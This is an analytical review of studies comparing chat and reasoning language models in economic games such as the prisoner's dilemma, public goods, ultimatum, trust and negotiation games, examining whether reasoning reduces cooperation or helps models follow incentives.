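Three of the games measure cooperation. In the dictator game, the model has 100 points and decides how many to give to a partner who has none. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players start with 100 points, and each either keeps them all or gives them all to the other, who receives double. If both give, they end with 200 points each, and if both keep, they end with 100 each. If only one gives, the giver ends with nothing and the keeper with 300. The public goods game is the four-player version described earlier, in which a player loses 50 points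 by contributing.

The table shows the average gift in the dictator game and the number of trials out of 100 in which the model cooperated in the other two games. The chat model's result comes first. In the Claude and Qwen rows, the two models compared have the same weights.

| Pair | Dictator game (points given) | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 49.6 → 42.0 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
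| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47.3 → 29.7 | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 48.8 → 27.6 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 41.0 → 32.1 | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off → on | 50.0 → 9.9 | 100 → 0 | 64 → 0 |

The reasoning model cooperated less in every pair and every game, but the size of the difference varied widely. DeepSeek-V3, a chat model, already defected in 97 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas, so there was almost no cooperation for reasoning to reduce. With thinking on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still contributed in 93 of 100 public goods games, while Qwen3-30B stopped contributing altogether. These two pairs are the best evidence on deliberation itself, and they suggest that its effect depends heavily on which developer's model is used.

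Greed alone doesn't explain the results of the dictator game. A purely selfish player would give nothing, but o1 gave 42 points on average and kept everything in only 16 trials. DeepSeek-V3 gave away almost half its points in the dictator game but hardly ever cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. Perhaps these models favour equal outcomes but expect little from their partners. A player like that would share 100 points with someone who has none, but would not give everything to a partner who might keep it and end up with 300. Li and Shirado did not ask the models what they expected the others to do, so their results cannot show whether greed or distrust kept the models from cooperating.

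The other three games measure whether a model will give up points to punish someone. In the ultimatum game, a partner offers the model a share of 100 points. If the model refuses, both get nothing. The model states the lowest offer it would accept, and a high minimum means it would give up points to penalise a stingy partner. In second-party punishment, the model has given 50 points to a partner who gave nothing back, and it can give up 6 points to remove 30 from that partner. In third-party punishment, it can do the same to a player who took points from somebody else.

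| Pair | Lowest acceptable offer | Punished own partner | Punished on another's behalf |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 10.0 → 6.8 | 13 → 4 | 98 → 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 9.2 → 7.6 | 100 → 74 | 100 → 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 10.0 → 21.9 | 90 → 79 | 95 → 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 20.1 → 22.1 | 92 → 74 | 97 → 100 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off → on | 27.5 → 21.2 | 96 → 57 | 100 → 59 |

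Reasoning models were less likely to punish their own partner in all five pairs, but results for the other two games are mixed. DeepSeek-R1 never contributed to the common fund, yet it gave up points to punish on someone else's behalf in all 100 trials and demanded twice as much as V3 in the ultimatum game. A player interested only in its own points would do neither. Punishing meant giving up only 6 points, though, while contributing to the fund meant giving up 50, so R1 may have been willing to give up a few points for others but not many.

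The order of the answer options could account for some of the chat models' cooperation. In the games with two options, cooperating or punishing was always Option A, and Li and Shirado leave randomising the order to future work. A model that favours the first option when it answers without reasoning first would seem willing both to cooperate and to punish, as Gemini 2.0 Flash did. Option order can't explain everything, because GPT-4o chose Option A only 13 times when it could punish its own partner.

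### More steps and more rounds

Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o write out a set number of reasoning steps before it chose in the public goods game. Its contribution rate fell from 0.96 with one step to 0.33 with 15, and most of the fall came by five or six steps. In a separate test, they showed GPT-4o its first answer and asked it to reflect, consider the outcomes and respond again, which lowered the rate by 57.7%.

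Both methods change more than how much the model thinks. Asking a model to reconsider may imply that its first answer was wrong. Writing extra steps can also lead the model to adopt a goal that the prompt didn't specify, as in the trial that ended with "ensure self-interest", and keeping the points is the right answer for a model with that goal. Asking GPT-4o to write 15 steps about how to help the group would show whether the number of steps or their goal made the difference.

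To test whether the reasoning models' choice not to give up points was better over time, Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four in every combination and had each group play ten rounds. After each round, the players learned what everyone had chosen and earned. All-GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points, while all-o1 groups averaged 740.

These totals seem to count only what a group gained beyond the points it received at the start of each round. Every contribution adds 100 points to the group's wealth, so four players who always contribute gain 4,000 points over ten rounds, close to GPT-4o's result. Including the 400 points that each group received every round raises the totals to 7,932 and 4,740. By this count, the o1 groups still did much worse, but they ended with about 60% as much as the GPT-4o groups instead of about a fifth.

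In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, at least in the early rounds, by keeping its points while GPT-4o contributed. GPT-4o then contributed less, and its contributions fell more steeply in groups with more o1 players. o1 contributed somewhat more than it did in all-o1 groups, so neither model was following a fixed rule. In groups with two players of each model, the overall contribution rate started at 57.5% and settled below 50%. Each o1 player that replaced a GPT-4o player lowered the group's total earnings.

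### Groups that can reward and punish

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues studied a game with better tools for sustaining cooperation. Seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent chooses between two groups, only one of which lets its members reward and punish each other. The agent then receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute to its group's fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund by 1.6 and shares it equally among the group's members. An agent that contributes *c* tokens therefore has

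20 − *c* + 1.6*C*/*n*

tokens after this stage, where *C* is the total contributed in its group and *n* is the number of members. If all seven are in the same group, each token contributed returns only about 0.23 tokens to the contributor.

Members of the group with sanctions get another 20 tokens that they can keep or spend. Each token spent either gives another member one token as a reward or takes three away as punishment. If everyone contributes fully and nobody punishes, each member ends the round with 52 tokens, compared with 40 if nobody contributes.

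A little punishment is enough to make contributing nothing unprofitable. In a group of seven, an agent that contributes nothing instead of 20 tokens gains about 15.4 tokens, but it loses 18 if each of the other six spends one token to punish it.

The researchers gave the agents no goal. They counted a contribution of 5 tokens or fewer as free-riding. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from a single run each, and the others are averages over five runs.

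| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding | Chose the group with sanctions | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.71 | 0% | 99.6% | 46.83 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 0% | 58.9% | 41.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 0% | 98.5% | 45.71 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 0% | 97.5% | 48.07 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.57 | 29.5% | 70.5% | 36.95 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.07 | 0% | 100% | 41.47 |
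| o3-mini, low effort | 9.28 | 7.2% | 42.9% | 43.71 |
| o1-preview | 9.24 | 51.4% | 47.6% | 43.49 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 69.3% | 28.0% | 39.83 |

Each of the four chat models contributed more than any of the reasoning models. But the phrase "become free-riders" in the paper's subtitle fits only some of the reasoning models. Contributions among o1-mini agents collapsed over the 15 rounds. At low and medium effort, o3-mini contributed close to 10 of its 20 tokens throughout, and at medium effort it never counted as a free-rider. Both o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort swung between high and low contributions.

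o3-mini also contributed more at higher reasoning effort, from 9.28 tokens at low effort to 11.07 at medium and 12.57 at high. If deliberation steadily reduced generosity, contributions should have fallen. The lower contributions of OpenAI's reasoning models must then have another cause, such as how OpenAI trained them, though a single run at high effort is weak evidence for a trend.

Yet o3-mini's payoff fell as its contributions rose. Only punishment destroys tokens in this game, and each act of punishment removes four, one from the punisher and three from the target. Rewards just move tokens between agents, so without punishment the average payoff would be 40 + 0.6*c̄*, where *c̄* is the average contribution. For o3-mini, this gives 45.6 tokens at low effort, 46.6 at medium and 47.5 at high. The actual payoffs were lower by 1.9, 5.2 and 10.6 tokens, so o3-mini agents must have punished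 each other more at each higher level of effort. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues likewise report that the ratio of punishments to rewards rose from 0.22 to 0.71 and then 0.88.

At high effort, most o3-mini agents contributed generously, some contributed almost nothing, and the group spent heavily on penalties that failed to get the free-riders to contribute. This looks more like poor coordination than selfishness, since agents paid for the penalties out of their own tokens. Humans in the 2006 experiment that inspired the game punished more often than they rewarded and still contributed 18.3 tokens on average, so punishment does not always fail. GPT-4o-mini had a similar problem to o3-mini's. It contributed more than GPT-4o but earned less than o1-preview and o3-mini at low or medium effort.

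Whether DeepSeek-V3 looked selfish or cooperative depended on the game. In Li and Shirado's public goods game, it contributed in 23 of 100 trials. In this experiment, it contributed 14 of 20 tokens on average and never free-rode. Here it could contribute part of its tokens, see what others had done and reward them for it.

### The comparison with human intuition

Li and Shirado compare their results with the human study that gave their paper its title, *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (Rand, Greene and Nowak, 2012). In one of that study's experiments, people who had to decide quickly contributed more than people who had to wait. Rand and his colleagues concluded that people cooperate by intuition and that reflection makes them more self-interested. Li and Shirado see a similar pattern in models, and their preprint reports average response times of 25.9 seconds for o1 and 1.9 seconds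 for GPT-4o.

The human finding has not held up well. In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated the experiment, making some people decide quickly and others wait. Across all participants, the quick group contributed 0.37 percentage points less than the slow group, compared with 8.6 points more in the original data. About two thirds of the quick group had missed the deadline. When people who broke the time rules were excluded, the quick group contributed 10.4 points more, but the groups were no longer random. The people who answered in time may have been those who already meant to cooperate and had less to think about.

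Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018), in *Is intuition really cooperative?*, designed tests to deal with this problem and found support for intuitive cooperation, but the wider evidence is weaker. Across 82 experiments that used various methods to make people rely on intuition, cooperation rose by about 2.2 percentage points on average. Six of these used instructions to follow emotion over reason, and without them the effect was about 1 point and no longer statistically significant. *Altruism, fast and slow?* combined 60 experiments on simple acts of giving and found an average effect of −0.015, indistinguishable from zero.

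The results for models don't depend on the human ones. The gap of 76 percentage points between GPT-4o and o1 in the public goods game is far larger than any effect in the human experiments. But if reflection hardly changes how much people cooperate, the human evidence is no reason to think that reasoning generally reduces cooperation, and the models' behaviour needs its own explanation.

Li and Shirado tentatively suggest that training on human feedback taught chat models to be generous, and that reasoning techniques carry over a competitive approach from programs that played games such as poker. The link to poker is unconvincing because DeepSeek-R1's rewards for correct mathematics and working code involved no opponent, yet R1 and Qwen3-30B in thinking mode were the least cooperative models in the prisoner's dilemma.

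### Low contributions and social skill

A low contribution is weak evidence that a model understands people badly, whatever the cause. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026), ten models chose how many rupees to give another player in the dictator game and how many to offer in the ultimatum game, where the other player can refuse. A player who understands the threat of refusal should offer at least as much in the ultimatum game as they give in the dictator game.

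The prompts adapted the instructions of a 2011 experiment in Northeast India, which said that a proposer would keep the most money by making the smallest possible offer, if the responder also cared only about money. The human participants offered 19% on average. DeepSeek-R1 offered 4%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 38%, and a model that the paper calls GPT-5.1 45%. (The paper's list of model identifiers gives GPT-5 for that model, and Claude Opus 4.5 for the one it calls Opus 4.1.) All three are reasoning models, so reasoning doesn't lead to a single level of generosity.

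R1's most common ultimatum offer was one rupee, although it knew how people tend to respond to low offers. In one published chain of thought about how to split 20 rupees, it recalled that people often reject offers below 20% because they seem unfair, wavered between one rupee and several more generous offers, and settled on 5. In another, it noted repeatedly that the instructions steered it towards offering one rupee. R1's generosity depended on what it took the task to be. It gave practically nothing in the dictator game, but had given 28% in Li and Shirado's version, where the prompt contained no such advice.

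GPT-4o was far more generous but less consistent. It gave about 46% in the dictator game but only 34% in the ultimatum game, where a low offer could be rejected. Polachek and colleagues found this pattern in half of the ten models and interpret it as a failure to see the strategic difference between the games. The ultimatum instructions also included a longer argument for low offers, which could also have lowered GPT-4o's offers. Under either explanation, its larger gifts don't show that it understood the other player's position better.

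The explanations that models gave in the game with sanctions raise the same doubt. An o1-mini agent in the group without sanctions wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff", which is true in any single round when several agents share the fund. A Llama agent contributed all 20 tokens to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". In a group of seven, contributing everything doesn't maximize an agent's own payoff unless other members reward contributors, which the agent also hoped for. The Llama agent was therefore either miscalculating or pursuing its own interest through those rewards. Its explanation may not be typical, because when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the agents' stated reasons, agents in cooperative groups gave cooperative arguments far more often than agents in groups where contributions collapsed.

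Cooperation can also be the wrong choice. Li and Shirado point out that free-riders exploit unconditional generosity, and that cooperation among people with harmful aims harms everyone else. Two companies that agree to keep prices high, for example, are cooperating at their customers' expense. Li and Shirado define social intelligence as getting good outcomes through interaction, which requires knowing when to cooperate. They state that they are not claiming current AI is incapable of this.

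The two 2025 studies show that the reasoning models of that time usually contributed less than chat models when contributing lowered their own payoff and nobody had told them what to aim for. The chat models that Tewolde and colleagues tested in 2026 also defected in one-off games, so this difference may be fading. To find out whether a model defects because it can't cooperate or because it has no incentive to, researchers have to change the payoffs so that cooperating earns it more than defecting.

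## Cooperation and trust when they can pay

The argument that low cooperation reveals poor social skill has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Reasoning models cooperate less than chat models in social dilemmas.
2. A player with good social skill would cooperate in these dilemmas.
3. Reasoning models therefore have less social skill than chat models.

The claim about how often models cooperate was true of most pairs researchers compared in 2025, but the claim about what a skilled player would do is harder to defend. Defecting is the dominant strategy in a one-off dilemma, so a player who understands everyone's position perfectly may still defect. The argument also assumes that chat models cooperate because they see how it helps the group. If they instead pick the friendlier option by default, or copy their partner, their cooperation isn't evidence of skill.

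In a game where cooperating is also best for the player, a model that cannot cooperate should still do badly, while a model that only lacked an incentive should start cooperating.

### The incentive-following account

Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, state the incentive-following account in a form that experiments can test: better reasoning helps a model act on the payoffs in its prompt, so it should lower cooperation where the payoffs reward defection and raise it where they reward cooperation. The free-riding in the 2025 public goods experiments fits this account, but a general decline in social skill would also explain it. Games that reward cooperation are a better test because the two explanations predict different results there.

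A perfectly selfish player would also cooperate whenever doing so benefited it, so the account doesn't imply that reasoning models are kind. It also doesn't easily explain why some models withhold help that they could give at no loss to themselves.

Downes and colleagues had 540 agents draw materials from a shared stock, but every agent always received what it asked for. Nobody could gain at anyone else's expense, so the experiment did not test the prediction. One result still suggests that models don't always act on payoffs. Some agents started with a balance of 50 units and lost 20 in each of eight periods, so they had to draw at least 13.75 units per period to survive. Of the 60 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents in this condition, 13 went bankrupt because they asked for too little, holding back for the group's sake even though this could not help the group.

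### A game in which cooperating is always best

In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, De Melo, Feng and colleagues compared three chat models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) with three reasoning models (Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2). They described the prisoner's dilemma as a choice between two investment projects, green (cooperate) and blue (defect). The harmony game used the same story with different payoffs. The table shows what a player earns in each game.

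| Game and choice | Partner chooses green | Partner chooses blue |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, green | 5 | 2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, blue | 7 | 3 |
| Harmony game, green | 8 | 7 |
| Harmony game, blue | 7 | 3 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player earns more by choosing blue (defecting), whatever the partner chooses. In the harmony game, green (cooperating) is the dominant strategy, so even a player who cares only about their own earnings and can't predict the partner's choice has reason to cooperate.

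The reasoning models always cooperated in the harmony game, but the chat models cooperated only about 60% of the time and made plain mistakes in their explanations. Claude 3.5 wrote that choosing blue would guarantee at least 7 points, although it would earn only 3 if the partner also chose blue. GPT-4o judged blue "likely safer" after a round in which both players had chosen it. The chat models mostly cooperated with partners who cooperated and defected against partners who defected, as if the payoffs had not changed.

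These mistakes made the chat models less cooperative, but they also raise doubts about why chat models cooperate in social dilemmas. A model that responds to its partner's last move in much the same way in both games has probably not weighed its own loss against the group's gain. Some of the apparent niceness of earlier chat models may therefore have come from misunderstanding the game.

It is less clear whether reasoning made the difference. De Melo and colleagues point out that the two groups of models also differ in training data, training on human feedback, size and safety training. When they reran the harmony game with the reasoning models set to minimum effort, the models cooperated in every round but one, in which Claude 4.6 defected to try to change the behaviour of a partner who kept choosing blue. If these models need little reasoning to find the right answer, much of their advantage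 probably comes from training.

Reasoning training isn't sufficient for full cooperation either. De Melo and colleagues tested six smaller open-weight models in the harmony game, and none cooperated fully, even though two, from Moonshot AI and Alibaba, were reasoning models. General capability could explain this just as well as reasoning.

### Twenty rounds with a scripted partner

In the main experiment, the models played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against what they believed was a person online. They first read that the partner had a cooperative reputation, a competitive one, or none. The partner then followed one of two scripts. Under the generous script, the partner always rewarded cooperation and was lenient towards defection. Under the extortionate script, the partner cooperated just often enough to make cooperating worthwhile for the model, but ensured that it scored higher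 than the model.

After each round, the models saw a picture of the partner's face. A cooperative partner looked happy after both had cooperated and regretful after exploiting the model. A competitive partner looked regretful in the first case and happy in the second. Some partners kept a neutral expression.

Overall, the reasoning models were no less cooperative than the chat models. They cooperated in 52% to 57% of rounds, compared with 43% for GPT-4o and 57% for Claude 3.5, the least and most cooperative of the chat models. They adjusted strongly to the partner, cooperating 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. The corresponding average for the older models with generous partners is 74%, although it seems to include human participants from an earlier study. (The paper's 33.4% for extortionate partners is probably a misprint. It repeats the figure for partners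 with a bad reputation, and the other averages imply a number in the twenties.)

The high cooperation with generous partners fits the incentive-following account, because these partners reward cooperation in later rounds. Claude 4.6 even cooperated with them in the last round, where defecting gives a higher payoff.

The low cooperation with extortionate partners is harder to explain by payoffs alone. William Press and Freeman Dyson, who described these strategies in 2012, showed that over a long game, a player earns most against an extortionist by always cooperating, although the extortionist gains even more. The reasoning models therefore probably lost points by refusing to cooperate. Claude 4.6 explained one defection as a signal that it would "not tolerate exploitation". Such a signal could make sense against a person who might change, but it could not change the strategy of a scripted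 partner.

The partner's facial expression had no significant overall effect on the reasoning models' choices, but it did affect the chat models' choices. The expression still clearly influenced the reasoning models' answers when the researchers asked how likely the partner was to cooperate next. When choosing, these models relied more on what the partner had done, which is reasonable if a partner smiles but keeps defecting.

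Another weakness of the comparison is that the reasoning models, but not the chat models, had to explain every decision in the main runs, and writing an explanation can change a choice.

Small reasoning models seem to handle repeated play less well. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters over 30 rounds, including against scripted partners that played generous or extortionate strategies. The chat models often kept cooperating after their partner had exploited them. The reasoning models put too much weight on the immediate payoff, which undermined cooperation that would have given them a higher total over the whole game. Several of them began to reciprocate when the prompt included a short reminder to maximise the total over all rounds.

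The reminder specified which total mattered, without changing the payoffs or teaching the models a new skill. So a model can follow incentives and still cooperate too little if it treats the current round as the whole problem. Jung and colleagues measure discrimination between partners as the cooperation rate with generous partners minus the rate with extortionate ones. Humans do well on this measure, but a player who maximized points against every partner might not, because always cooperating can be the best reply to an extortionist.

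### Changing the rules around a dilemma

Tewolde and colleagues kept the dilemmas but changed the rules around them. They told each model to maximise its own points, so the games tested whether it could recognise when cooperation served that goal. In the one-off games, Gemini 3 Flash almost always defected, even with reasoning turned off and instructions to give only its decision. This makes it hard to attribute recent models' defection to deliberation.

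The researchers then added four kinds of arrangement that can make cooperation worthwhile:

- **Repetition:** The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, and see what everyone did in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** Players change partners every round and see the new partner's recent record. A fuller version also shows how that partner's earlier partners had behaved towards others.
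- **Mediation:** Players can hand their decision to the neutral program described earlier.
- **Contracts:** Players can agree in advance to pay each other depending on what they do.

For mediation and contracts, the models themselves proposed the plans and voted on them, and then decided whether to use the winning one.

A contract can remove the dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, a lone defector gets 3 points and the cooperator gets 0. If both players agree that a lone defector must pay the cooperator 2 points, the defector ends with 1 point and the cooperator with 2. Cooperating then earns 2 points whatever the other player does, and defecting earns 1, so cooperation becomes the dominant strategy.

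The other three arrangements make cooperation depend on what other players do. A mediator can be set to cooperate only if every player delegates to it. When the game repeats or players have reputations, a player who defects can lose others' cooperation in later rounds. Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four kinds of arrangement can support full cooperation among self-interested players, as long as another round is likely enough in the games that repeat.

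The next table shows how much of the possible gain the models achieved on average. A score of 0% is the payoff if everyone defects, and 100% is the payoff if everyone cooperates. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, both sell at the lower price, and the cheaper seller gains 2 points while the other loses 2. Each seller therefore gains by slightly undercutting the other, until both charge 2.

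| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation, partner's record | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

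The models that defected in one-off games were clearly able to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify the reasons the models gave for their choices. The most common were individual gain and strategic equilibrium, even under arrangements where the models cooperated.

But payoffs don't explain all of the variation. If partners respond to a defection by defecting forever, cooperation is worthwhile in both the prisoner's dilemma and the three-player public goods game when the probability of another round is at least ½. Yet the models achieved 77% of the possible gain in the prisoner's dilemma and only 33% in the public goods game. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round of the public goods game, before any other player had defected. With three players, one defector is also enough to make the other two stop cooperating.

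The researchers also simulated populations in which models that earned more gradually became more common. This reduced cooperation in one-off games, where the average gain fell from 7% to 2%. Cooperation spread when the games included repetition, mediation or contracts, and the average gain rose to at least 99%.

### Gemini with and without reasoning, and GPT-4o

Each model's individual score measures how well it did for itself, on the same scale but with 1 in place of 100%. A model can score below 0 if others exploit it, or above 1 if it receives payments under a contract.

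| Arrangement | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning on | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning off | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-30B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.09 | −0.13 |
| Repetition | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
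| Mediation | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Contracts | 1.06 | 1.14 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.45 |

GPT-4o was the most generous model in one-off games but earned the least in them. It also earned the least when the games added repetition, mediation or contracts, and ranked in the middle only when they added reputation. Its generosity therefore didn't reflect a better grasp of how to reach cooperation that benefits everyone. With mediation, it often failed to delegate even when delegating was the best choice.

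Gemini 3 Flash did about equally well with reasoning on and off. With reasoning off, it scored slightly higher under repetition and contracts and slightly lower under reputation and mediation. Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of models only three times, and these differences are small compared with the uncertainty.

This same-weights comparison doesn't support the idea that thinking longer makes a model less cooperative, or show that thinking helps it follow incentives. Gemini 3 Flash may already have learned in training what to do in such games. The result fits the incentive-following account if better reasoning includes what a model learned from reasoning training, but then the result is weak evidence about deliberation.

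GPT-5.2 also had trouble in the stag hunt, a game where cooperation should have been easier. Two players do best if both hunt a stag, but a player who hunts it alone does badly, so each may choose a safer option. Hunting the stag together and both playing safe are both Nash equilibria. Unlike the harmony game, the stag hunt requires each player to trust that the other will cooperate. A successful joint hunt is worth 5 points. Without any added arrangement, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.4 and Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning off averaged 4.3.

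### Trusting a partner who could keep everything

The payoffs of the trust game determine how confident an investor has to be before investing. Let *q* be the probability that the partner shares. Investing then earns 10*q* on average, and holding back earns

6*q* + 4(1 − *q*) = 4 + 2*q*.

Investing is better if 10*q* is greater than 4 + 2*q*, which is true when *q* is above ½. An investor who expects the partner to share 40% of the time should hold back, and one who expects 60% should invest, even if both are equally selfish and equally good at reasoning. In a single round, keeping everything is the partner's dominant strategy, so an investor who expects a self-interested partner sets *q* at 0 and holds back.

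Repetition can make the partner trustworthy. Suppose the investor invests until the partner first keeps everything, after which neither cooperates again. If δ is the probability of another round, a partner who always shares expects 10/(1 − δ) points. A partner who keeps everything in the first round gets 20 points and then 4 in every later round, for an expected total of 20 + 4δ/(1 − δ). Sharing is at least as good if

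10 ≥ 20(1 − δ) + 4δ,

which is true when δ is ⅝ or more. At the 0.8 that Tewolde and colleagues used, sharing is worth 50 points and keeping everything is worth 36. The investor has no reason to deviate, because holding back from a partner who shares lowers the investor's payoff from 10 to 6.

The models behaved much as this calculation suggests. Their average payoff was 4.6 points in the one-off game, close to the 4 points each player gets without trust, and 9.3 out of a possible 10 when the game was repeated. The recent models therefore refused to invest in a single round because they expected a partner with no reason to share to keep everything, not because they can't build trust.

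Models can also cooperate in a single round if they expect the other player to decide as they do. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gave models a score from 0% to 100% for how similar the other player was to them. In a prisoner's dilemma, six of the nine models moved from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, while GPT-4o mixed its choices at every similarity score. Higher reasoning effort brought behaviour closer to a formal model of similarity-based cooperation.

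To see why similarity could matter, suppose both players make the same choice with probability *s*. With the payoffs of Tewolde and colleagues, cooperating earns 2*s* on average and defecting earns *s* + 3(1 − *s*), so cooperating is better when *s* is above ¾. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate, since one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. Still, the same models can defect or cooperate in a one-off game, depending on what they know about the other player. The effect was much weaker in a public goods game with more than two players.

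### Reputation among strangers

Repetition encourages cooperation through direct reciprocity, in which people help those who have helped them. In indirect reciprocity, people help those who have helped others. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies indirect reciprocity in a donation game. In each round, a donor can give up an amount *c* so that a stranger receives a larger amount *b*. The donor becomes the recipient in the next round, with a new donor, and no two players meet twice.

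If nobody else learns what a donor did, helping is never worthwhile for a self-interested player. It can become worthwhile if recipients tell the whole group. Suppose that everyone helps those who have never refused to help, and nobody helps the rest. A donor who helps loses *c* now and gains *b* in the next round, which is worth γ*b* today if γ is the weight a player gives to a payoff one round later. Helping therefore pays if

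γ*b* ≥ *c*.

If the helper loses 1 point and the recipient gains 5, γ only has to be 0.2 or more. The same condition applies to every later pair of rounds. Gossip thus changes the incentive from defection to cooperation, as long as others act on what they hear.

Zhu and colleagues report that reasoning models helped when a good reputation could earn them a reward and withheld help when it could not, whereas chat models sometimes helped at a loss. The incentive-following account predicts this pattern. The researchers changed the flow of information in the game and kept the cost of helping the same. They contrast their result with the finding of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues that reasoning models free-ride.

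The results may reflect model strength more than the difference between reasoning and chat models. Without gossip, GPT-4o mini helped in 36% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 8%, but DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, also chat models, never did, so the over-cooperation came mainly from one model. The group that Zhu and colleagues call reasoning models also includes two chat models, Kimi-K2-Instruct and Qwen3-235B-Instruct. Every agent had a step for reflecting on its aims and a prompt with instructions to pursue its own interest.

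In *CoopEval*, by contrast, reputation was the least effective arrangement. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. The difference may come from the kind of information the models received. A bare record of defections doesn't show whether a player was greedy or was punishing someone else. In the gossip experiment, witnesses described what had happened and could express approval or criticism in five tones. Zhu and colleagues found that simple good-or-bad labels could not fully replace these messages.

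When Tewolde and colleagues raised the probability of future rounds in the prisoner's dilemma from 0.7 to 0.8 and then 0.9, the share of the possible gain fell from 54% to 41% and then 32% in the version that showed only the partner's record. A higher probability should encourage cooperation, because it makes a good reputation more valuable. With the fuller record, there was no steady trend. These are averages over six models and only a few repetitions, but they suggest that models can recognise the general value of a reputation without responding correctly to changes in that value.

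### Negotiation

In a negotiation, both sides want a deal, but each prefers a different one. In *The Price of Thought*, Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues (2025) had models negotiate with copies of themselves in English, German and Italian.

In one game, Deal or No Deal, two players divide a set of items, and neither knows what the items are worth to the other. The paper gives an example with one book, two hats and two balls. For player A, a ball is worth 4 points, a hat 1 and the book 0. For player B, the book is worth 6 points and each of the other items 1. If A takes the balls and a hat while B takes the book and the other hat, A gets 9 points and B gets 7. No other division gives a higher total. If each player took one ball and one hat and A also took the book, A would get 5 points and B would get 2. The players can find the better deal by telling each other which items they value most.

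In Clean Up, each player sees only their own grid of objects, and both must rearrange their objects until the grids match. In Air Balloon Survival, the players choose which items to keep on a sinking balloon, given a weight limit and private preferences. The table shows average scores out of 100 across all three games and languages.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.1 | 92.5 |
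| GPT-5-mini | 61.4 | 90.5 |
| Claude 4 | 62.6 | 86.6 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 10.8 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3-80B | 19.0 | 75.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.7 | 15.1 |

Reasoning helped every model except Llama. The Llama and Qwen rows each compare two separately trained versions. For Llama, these are the original chat model and a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The first four rows come closer to comparing the same weights with reasoning on and off, although "off" for the GPT-5 models probably means minimal reasoning effort.

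These gains are good evidence that reasoning can help two parties reach an agreement that suits both. They don't show that reasoning makes a model a tougher negotiator, because the scoring rewards joint results. In the balloon game, for instance, a deal that benefits one player far more than the other gets a low score.

Some of the improvement also has little to do with understanding the other side. The score combines the quality of the result with the share of games that the models finished without breaking the rules, so a model gains points by formatting its messages correctly. In English, Claude 4 rose only from 90.1 to 94.4 in Deal or No Deal, but from 26.2 to 83.8 in the balloon game, where players must choose a valuable combination of up to 35 items under a weight limit. That problem is difficult even for one person working alone. But GPT-5 rose from 32.3 to 87.9 in Deal or No Deal,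 where the arithmetic is simple and the main difficulty is finding out what the other player wants.

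## Teamwork towards a shared goal

Teamwork means working with others towards a common goal, with no conflict of interest between the members. Nobody gains by defecting, so social dilemmas can't explain why a team fails. Its members may still be unwilling to help, or they may be willing but bad at coordinating. If a colleague never sends a file, the person waiting for it can't easily tell whether the colleague is withholding it or has lost track of the request.

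### Sharing information for free

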